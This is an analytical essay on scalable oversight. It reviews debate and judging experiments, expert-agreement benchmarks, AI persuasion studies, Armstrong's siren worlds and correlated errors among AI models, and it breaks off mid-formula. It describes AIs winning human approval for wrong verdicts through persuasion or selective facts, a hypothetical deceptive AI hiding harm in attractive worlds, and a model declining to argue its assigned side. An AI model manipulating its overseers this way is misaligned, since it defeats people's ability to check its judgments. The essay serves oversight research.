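Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. Judges answered two-choice questions about stories they had not read, while two AIs that had the text argued for opposite answers and quoted from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with the debates and 48% without help.

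Much of this gain may have come from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage themselves. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they gave weaker AI judges mathematics, coding and logic problems without hiding any information from them. Debate still beat consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Moral disputes are often more like Kenton's problems than Khan's, because two people can know all the same facts about a farm and still disagree about whether what it does is wrong.

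Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it, a second AI agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the same judge hearing only from the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Adding the second AI raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no real difference in the other two.

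The puzzles are the clearest case of a judge recognizing what it could not have produced. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. Flash became 14 points better at judging solutions when Pro acted as proposer and critic.

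Critiques helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking its word. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, judges checked far less after receiving a critique. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result holds in subjects where no program can check the answer.

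There is reason to think it might not. A critic can show Flash an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, and Flash can compare the two grids square by square. A critic of a moral argument can describe a case that it seems to get wrong, but the judge can only compare the argument's verdict on that case with her own.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative method in which two AIs work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative method, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given difference in ability, but every method failed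 more often as the supervised AI grew stronger. An AI able to work out where centuries of reflection would lead would be much further ahead of its judges than Pro is of Flash.

### Judges who start out wrong

An idealized verdict is most useful where people's present beliefs are mistaken, so it matters how debate affects judges who start with the wrong view. Rahman and colleagues studied this in 2025 with human judges and claims about COVID-19. Overall, judges were about 10 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only about 5 points for skeptics.

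Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited people without expertise in these subjects. About half of these people held a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers ran the same test on AI judges and told some of them in advance to hold a true or false belief.

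| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Humans, debate and a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold a true belief, debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 told to hold a false belief, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |

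The human result is encouraging but modest. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges who heard a single adviser ended about 9 percentage points less accurate, but each group had fewer than 100 judges, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. When the researchers asked other judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, 58.4% were right, which chance could also explain.

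Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further toward whatever belief the researchers had given it, as if both sides' arguments mainly gave it reasons to keep that belief. Some other models did correct themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold a false belief, went from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, though it was still usually wrong. Many people hold moral beliefs more firmly than beliefs about aircraft, so on moral questions they may behave more like the models given a fixed belief than like the human volunteers.

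Discussion among judges didn't reliably favor the truth either. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues note that the first result could challenge the assumption behind debate that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The difference between the panels suggests that agreement can depend as much on which models are on the panel as on the arguments.

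Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Human judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but the roughly 28% who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Carro's team could measure this only because they knew the correct answers. Nobody knows whether a person who feels 85% sure about a moral argument is right more often than someone who feels 60% sure.

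### Scoring judgment by agreement

When a question has no answer key, researchers usually score an AI by how often it agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. In the benchmark, an AI has to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

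Estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% for judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

Baig and colleagues found that the best AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, while other leading models scored as low as about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. Fable 5 did better on pairs written for different research questions, scoring 69%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

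It is less clear what agreement with the experts would show. Suppose two experts judge independently, and each picks the truly better proposal with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77% is equally consistent with experts who are each right about 87% of the time and experts who are each right about 13% of the time. For research proposals we can dismiss the second possibility, because researchers have seen many experiments succeed and fail and would have noticed if their judgment was usually wrong. In ethics, nothing outside the experts' opinions would reveal that kind of error. Real experts also share teachers and reading lists, so they can agree far more often than independent experts would without being more accurate.

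Scoring an AI by its agreement with experts also caps the score of an AI that is better than they are. If the experts' preferences are right 87% of the time, an AI that always picks the better proposal will match them on only 87% of pairs, and the benchmark will count its correct answers on the other 13% as mistakes. When someone later carries out the proposed experiments, researchers could avoid this by scoring the judgments against the results. An AI that seemed worse than the experts when scored by agreement might then beat them. Researchers can't do this for moral arguments, because nobody has comparable results for them.

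Some failures show up whichever experts supply the labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared AI judgments of 327 research proposals with those of reviewers at a major AI conference, who had seen the finished work, and with those of experts who saw only the proposals. By either standard, the AIs approved about 65% of the weak proposals. A more aggressive prompt made them harsher but only slightly better at telling weak proposals from sound ones. They caught about 85% of the weak ones, but their overall score rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must have started rejecting many sound ones too.

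### How far philosophers agree

A benchmark like *TASTE* for moral arguments would need experts who agree, but philosophers disagree on the most general moral questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers received nearly 1,800 responses. About 37% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% toward deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% toward consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could favor more than one view, but with shares like these, two philosophers picked at random would share a theory only about a third of the time, about as often as if each had chosen one of the three at random.

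They were divided about farming too. About 48% thought eating meat was permissible in ordinary circumstances, 27% would allow animal products such as milk but not meat, and 18% would allow neither.

Philosophers agree more about some particular cases. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 13% would not. Their answers to such cases can change, though, with the order in which they read them. Researchers could build a benchmark from the cases where most experts agree, as Baig and colleagues did. But people would hardly need an AI's verdict on those cases, and the benchmark would be weak evidence of whether anyone can recognize a good argument on questions that divide experts.

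Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate. Philosophers work out how to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, they might propose that right action means producing the most pleasure, see what this implies about the trolley problem, and revise either the theory or their opinion of the case. AIs will have to extend human concepts to new situations, and Carlsmith wants them to do it in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy because he thinks there may be no objectively correct method, especially in ethics.

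Other subjects also have claims that are hard to test. Nobody in 2025 could check a forecast about 2027, but researchers could grade the same forecaster on forecasts that resolved sooner. Carlsmith points out that philosophers never get such feedback, especially in ethics. People can observe which views become popular, but that doesn't show which views are right.

He distinguishes an AI's capability for human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability, because they will know how people would extend their concepts. He worries more about whether they will reason that way when they could reason differently. An AI might know which considerations would persuade people after long thought and still build its argument from the ones that persuade them quickly.

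Judges' approval would help to shape the AI's disposition. If trainers reward an AI for arguments that judges consider good, and the judges can't tell good moral arguments from bad ones, the AI will learn to produce whatever they approve of. Carlsmith defines the philosophy he wants as the kind people would endorse on reflection, so grading it properly would require already having the answer people want from the AI. He thinks researchers can still make progress, for example by studying how AIs change their views when given a chance to reflect. A commenter on his essay doubted that existing methods could overcome slow, expensive human feedback and the lack of any trustworthy foundation.

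Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This result is a reason to doubt that an AI's skill at proving theorems carries over to moral reflection. It also shows that experts can recognize work worse than their own, which is easier than recognizing better work. Because experts set the standard on many open-ended tasks, part of any gap in performance between the two kinds of task could come from how researchers measure it.

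### Counterexamples nobody had thought of

Optimists can reply that people often recognize a decisive counterexample as soon as they hear it. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock at three o'clock, and it shows three only because it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases with this structure in a three-page paper, and most philosophers soon agreed that the definition had failed, though very few of them could have written the paper.

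If moral arguments work like this, a judge doesn't need to match the AI's ability. She can rely on a second AI to find the case that refutes the first AI's principle, much as Flash relied on Pro to point to the wrong grid. Carlsmith's proposals depend on a similar hope. He wants trainers to use people's best ability to evaluate philosophical reasoning, including reasoning that no person could have produced.

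Counterexamples are less decisive in ethics than in mathematics, where a conjecture about all numbers is false if it fails for one. The usual counterexample to consequentialism is a surgeon who could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Nearly everyone finds this horrifying. Yet almost a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favored consequentialism, and they had certainly heard of the surgeon. Some consequentialists say that killing the visitor would have bad effects that the story leaves out, and others accept that killing him would be right if the story were true.

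A moral counterexample also persuades people because of what they already believe. A slaveholder could have rejected the principle that everyone has equal rights because it implied that he must free his slaves, and this objection might have seemed as decisive to him as Gettier's cases. The method works well for showing people that their principles conflict with their firmest opinions, but it works badly when those opinions are wrong.

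Refuting a moral principle also doesn't show what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Even if a critic found a convincing counterexample to every argument anyone has offered for farming animals, people might still farm them after a thousand years of reflection, for reasons nobody has thought of yet.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes an "escalating ladder" plan in which philosophers would evaluate AIs for philosophical competence, and so create some that are better at philosophy than people are now. The first step could work if the optimists are right that philosophers can recognize reasoning somewhat better than their own. But if philosophers can recognize only reasoning that resembles their own, they will select AIs that share their blind spots. In discussing another plan, Forethought also acknowledges that good reasoning may differ between questions with checkable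 answers and questions without them.

### An experiment that could decide it

Gettier's success shows that people accept some good counterexamples they had not thought of. To judge how strongly their acceptance supports a counterexample, we also need to know how often they accept bad ones. A capable AI could probably find a persuasive counterexample to almost any moral principle, sound or unsound. No experiment described so far has measured both acceptance rates for moral arguments.

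To test the judges, researchers need moral arguments whose quality they can establish without asking the judges. They could recruit several hundred people who disagree about a set of moral questions and have them study the questions for a year without help from AI. They would keep the questions on which the two sides reached agreement, and record which objections had changed people's minds for good and which had seemed strong only at first.

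New judges would then read the original arguments and write down every objection they could think of. The researchers would exclude anyone who found the important objection on their own, since the experiment is about arguments that judges could not have made. Half of the remaining judges would read an objection that had lasted the year. The other half would read one that had not, which an AI had made as convincing as possible.

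Suppose 80% of judges accept the lasting objections and 20% accept the others. A judge's acceptance would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the probability that an objection is sound from 20% to 50%. If 70% accepted the others, the ratio would be about 1.14, and the probability would rise only to 22%. The same judges should also take the test with arguments in logic and probability, where the answers are certain. If they could separate good objections from bad ones there but not in ethics, that would be strong evidence for the view that moral reasons can't be checked.

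The AI's verdict is a claim about what people would conclude after reflecting, and a year of study is a short piece of reflection that someone has actually done. The experiment is therefore relevant to the verdict even if a year of study might lead both sides into the same mistake. That risk is a fair objection to using the experiment as a test of moral truth. Researchers could repeat the test with objections that had lasted a month, a year and five years, to see whether judges found the longer-lasting ones harder to recognize. If hardly any question ever brought the two sides together, the researchers would have too little to score the judges against, which would itself be a problem for checking a verdict through its reasons.

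## Does endorsement count when a persuasive AI obtained it?

One way to check an AI's claim about what people would value is to have the AI explain its verdict and ask whether they endorse it. Endorsement here means approving of a verdict after someone has shown or explained it to you. Because the AI chooses the explanation, it influences the evidence meant to check its claim. If it is persuasive enough, people will endorse the verdict whether or not it is right.

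### What approval is worth

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a nearly useless check, that 95% of people approve a right verdict and 90% approve a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so if the verdict had a 50% chance of being right, one person's approval raises that only to about 51%. A refusal would lower it to about 33%, because people refuse wrong verdicts twice as often as right ones.

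Asking more people would still leave them unsure whether a verdict was right. A survey of 1,000 could easily tell 95% approval from 90%, but nobody knows the approval rates for long-distance verdicts, and the rates would vary, with some right verdicts being unpopular and some wrong ones popular.

Persuasion narrows the gap between the two approval rates even if the AI doesn't favor wrong verdicts. Suppose that, without persuasion, 80% of people would approve a right verdict and 40% would approve a wrong one. The AI then talks to everyone who would refuse and persuades the same share c of them whether the verdict is right or wrong.

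Likelihood ratio = (0.8 + 0.2c) ÷ (0.4 + 0.6c)

| Share of refusers won over | Approve if right | Approve if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 1.04 | 51% |

Persuasion wins more additional approval for a wrong verdict than for a right one, because more people would otherwise have rejected the wrong one. Near-unanimous approval may therefore be a sign that the AI is persuasive rather than right.

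### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that is secretly evil but has to be honest in nearly everything it does. At people's request, it designs future worlds. They inspect the designs and approve the ones they like, and the AI's plan then brings about an approved world exactly as promised. The AI can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present, so it would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering in details too complex for people to inspect.

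Armstrong thought he might fall for such a world himself. It might seem strange and even frightening at first, but hint at something worth exploring. The longer he explored it, the better he would seem to understand his own values, and each doubt would become a new confirmation. To the person inspecting the world, this would feel just like the moral insight that an idealized verdict is supposed to provide.

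The argument also works without an evil AI. An inspector can apply only a limited set of tests, and a future universe is vast, so some possible worlds pass every test and are still terrible. A search for the world that best passes the tests could select one of these. Armstrong also described marketing worlds, which are optimized to impress the inspector but contain no deliberately hidden evil. Worlds that really are good would rarely score higher. He compared a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets that can display any feeling on demand. The puppets would score higher on a test of visible happiness, because happy people don't spend all their time displaying their happiness to an observer.

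Searching more outcomes makes this problem worse. Suppose 1 in 100 possible outcomes is good, and the inspector gives each of these a score of 90. One in a million is a siren, a terrible outcome that scores 99, and the rest score below 90. An AI looks at some number of outcomes at random and picks the one with the highest score.

| Outcomes searched | Chance the winner is good | Chance the winner is a siren |
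|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

A short search usually finds something good, but a very long one finds the rare outcome whose score the inspector gets badly wrong, even though nobody meant to deceive her.

Armstrong proposed searching less, for example by taking the first acceptable world or by comparing only realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions would give people 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, futures to compare. He thought a set this small was unlikely to include a marketing world, provided none of the decisions involved turning on an AI that was seeking the inspector's approval. Whether he was right depends on how rare marketing worlds are. If they were as common as the sirens in the table, 33.6 million futures would contain about 34 of them.

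An AI can run the same kind of search over explanations. If it drafts many explanations of its verdict and shows people the one they are most likely to approve, that explanation may appeal to them for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a small version of this search in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In their experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to argue for a particular position. In one condition, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two open models, this selection increased the effect on people's opinions by 2.3 percentage points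 and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Of eight persuasion strategies, presenting facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. But it made a recent version of GPT-4o less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of its claims as accurate under this strategy and 78% under the others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

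Persuasion depended mainly on how many claims a model made, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. The false claims themselves probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI that is only trying to be convincing could therefore mislead people about a verdict without planning to deceive them, and a lie detector might detect nothing.

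*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study's 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AIs moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If an AI persuaded 48% of the people who would otherwise have refused its verdict to accept it, the likelihood ratio in the earlier example would fall from 2 to 1.3.

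The AIs' advantage came from writing more and doing it faster. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words every 92 seconds, they did no better than debaters who had practiced against an AI. People also had trouble noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

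Hidden persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

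Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also sees no evidence that the large effects in studies carry over to the real world. But people asked to endorse a verdict would be in a situation much more like the study, because officials would invite them to hear the AI's case. That kind of conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

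### From political opinions to moral ones

Most of the political effects faded. When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

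These results show that an AI can change what people say about a policy, but they are weak evidence that it can permanently change what people care about. Someone might shift 12 points on rail ownership without revising any deep moral belief. Still, an AI seeking permission for something irreversible needs people's approval only on the day they decide, and it may not have to convince them fully. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen those views had no comparable effect. People could stop opposing a verdict because they had lost confidence in their objections, without gaining a good reason to believe it.

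Experiments on moral judgments are smaller, and the effects don't always fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient, and the changes were larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realize that this chatbot was meant to persuade them, and they rated the two as equally convincing. A study this small needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that AI's moral influence wears off.

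AIs can also push people toward opposing moral theories. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a chatbot built around duties made people's judgments about 0.8 standard deviations more duty-based, relative to a control group. A chatbot built around good consequences made another group's judgments about 0.7 standard deviations more utilitarian. If the groups started out alike, the two chatbots can't both have been moving people toward what they would think after ideal reflection.

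People's approval in these studies adds something to the AI's own claim only if they were following its reasons, not just deferring to it. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this by having an AI support its moral advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or none at all. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), advice with reasoning influenced people about as much as human social pressure did, while unexplained advice had a weaker effect.

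These studies disagree about how much giving reasons adds to persuasion. Even if it adds a lot, approval would be informative only if people also rejected bad reasons that sounded good, which is much harder than rejecting absurd ones.

### Telling insight from manipulation

When someone changes her mind after talking to an AI, she may have learned something, or the AI may have manipulated her. To tell these apart, Carlsmith considers asking whether the method of persuasion would have worked whatever claim it was used to support. For example, if a fiery speaker could convince her of anything, her agreement with him is suspect.

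Carlsmith doubts that this test is enough. People love their families and hometowns largely because they grew up with them, and they would have loved different ones just as much, but hardly anyone considers this manipulation. The test is also hard to justify if there are no independent moral truths. People distrust Bob about arithmetic because his power to convince them has nothing to do with whether he is right. The same complaint about values makes no sense if there is nothing to be right about. Finally, some manipulation works only because of its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might consider the novel brainwashing until she reads it and then call it a revelation.

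An AI's verdict about what people would value after ideal reflection is a prediction, so it can be true or false even if there are no moral facts. This makes the objection about moral truth weaker here. But if the AI could just as easily have convinced people that reflection leads to the opposite conclusion, their agreement is no evidence of where reflection leads.

The novel is a more serious problem. An AI might know of an argument that persuades people only of the AI's own verdict, and does so by exploiting a weakness in how they think. Readers' later approval can't show that reading the argument was part of good reflection, because the argument produced that approval. So people should discount endorsements that an AI obtained by a method that would have worked for any conclusion, but the fact that a method works for only one conclusion is just a weak reason to trust the endorsements it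 produces.

### Arguing the opposite to another group

Researchers can carry out Carlsmith's test by having the same AI argue for opposite conclusions to two randomly chosen groups. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it.

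Fact-checks rated about 91% of the theories false, so the AI was roughly as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. People even rated its arguments as stronger when it defended a theory. The average change in opinion was therefore almost no help in telling which side was right.

Large changes were more informative. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward its side, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. If we assume the case against the theory is right, a change of this size has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would raise a 50% probability that the AI argued for the right side to about 70%. Costello and colleagues noticed this difference only after seeing the data, but they found it again in a later experiment with newer models.

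Requiring accuracy also helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. However, it could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An AI summarizing a thousand years of reflection would have far more opportunity to do this, and nobody could check what it had omitted.

Such a comparison is fair only if the AI puts equal effort into arguing both sides. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories even when told to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points in the group where it was supposed to rise. People moved toward the truth because the model wouldn't argue for the falsehood, not because they saw through a good case for it. An AI could similarly win approval for its verdict by making a weak case for the alternative, and the verdict would then seem better on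 its merits. Designers should therefore have a separately built AI, rewarded for winning, argue for the alternative.

People's starting opinions could distort the comparison too. If most people already lean toward a verdict, the group that hears the case for it will approve more often even if both cases are equally poor. Researchers would need to record opinions beforehand and include a third group that hears neither side.

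### Warnings, delays and opposing advisers

Telling people what an AI is trying to do makes them harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot promoting a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including the instruction to conceal its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

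A warning like this would reduce support for right verdicts as well as wrong ones. It would still make approval more informative in the earlier example, because the AI would win over a smaller share of refusers, moving the likelihood ratio back toward 2. But it can't raise the ratio above 2, which measures how well people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones before the AI spoke. If they couldn't tell them apart then, a warning wouldn't enable them to.

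Waiting has the same limit. Suppose the AI first persuades 48% of refusers, and this share then falls to about 7%, fading as much as opinions did in the 2026 experiments. The likelihood ratio would recover from 1.3 to about 1.8. The AI would have to stay silent while people wait, since repeated conversations might sustain its influence. Waiting would also fail if moral persuasion grows stronger with time, as it seemed to among the 53 people who discussed moral scenarios.

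Opposing advisers could do more, because they can give people reasons they didn't have. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants it had misled them and used a second AI to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. When the first AI had argued against a theory, its effect remained after later corrections. The corrections therefore worked as a useful check should, undoing the effect of the misleading case but not the sounder one.

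The second AI could point to specific false claims. It would often lack that advantage in a moral dispute, where, as in the debate experiments, a critic may have no factual mistake to expose. The second AI might then win people over just by speaking last, so researchers should randomize the order and see whether the result changes.

### A result that would make endorsement count

People's approval would be good evidence again if they approved right verdicts much more often than wrong ones, even after a capable AI had made the best case it could for each. To measure this for moral questions, researchers could treat as right the conclusions people came to agree on during the year of study proposed earlier. Some new participants would hear an AI argue for one of those conclusions, and others would hear it argue for a conclusion that people had abandoned. Everyone would then hear from an opposing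 AI, wait several months and vote.

The test should let the AI choose the abandoned conclusions it can make most attractive. Testing people on randomly chosen mistakes would miss siren worlds, which are dangerous because they were selected for winning people's approval.

A likelihood ratio of 4 would raise even odds to 80%. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of 19, for example if 95% of participants approved the lasting conclusions and only 5% approved the abandoned ones. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with increasingly persuasive AIs. If the ratio stayed at 4, people could reasonably give some weight to endorsements obtained by an AI slightly more persuasive than those tested. If it fell from 4 to 2 and then to 1.3, they should expect endorsements obtained by a much more persuasive AI to provide almost no evidence.

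## Does agreement between separately built systems show they are right?

Designers could check a verdict by asking more AIs instead of asking people to approve it. Suppose three companies each build an AI, give it the same definition of ideal reflection and keep it from communicating with the others. If all three AIs conclude that people would give up farming animals, their agreement may be strong evidence, depending mostly on how often the AIs make the same mistake.

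### What three matching answers are worth

Suppose three AIs are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, agreement raises the odds that the shared answer is right to 729 to 1.

Now suppose the AIs share a flaw that makes all three wrong 8% of the time. Each is still right 90% of the time overall, so in the other 92% of cases, each makes a mistake of its own about 2.2% of the time.

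P(all right) = 0.92 × 0.978³ ≈ 0.861

P(all wrong) = 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.080

The odds are now only about 11 to 1. A single AI would have given odds of 9 to 1, so the other two add very little. Adding more AIs can never raise the odds above 0.92 ÷ 0.08, or 11.5 to 1. Ten AIs that all agree would give odds of about 9 to 1, slightly worse than three, because without the flaw at least one of the ten would disagree about 20% of the time, while with the flaw they always agree.

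People can't distinguish these situations by counting how often the AIs agree. The three AIs with the shared flaw agree on 94.1% of questions. Three independent AIs that were each right 98% of the time would agree just as often, but their agreement would favor the shared answer by more than 100,000 to 1. To tell which kind they had, people would need to know the right answers to some of the questions.

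### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The calculations that made this look reliable assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

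Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs.

Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

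Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot that three points lie on a line if they form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

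Their experiment had two advantages that a test of AI verdicts would lack. They had carefully corrected the specification beforehand and blamed none of the shared mistakes on it. They also took the right answers from a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases. They acknowledged that they would not have noticed a mistake in all 28 programs. A test of AI verdicts would likewise miss any mistake that all the AIs shared.

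### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

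*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 130 models. The researchers grouped models by ability, compared only those from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. An AI that could predict the result of ideal reflection would be far more capable than any of these, so if the trend continues, several such AIs might share most of their mistakes.

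One way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent votes a group of models is worth. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

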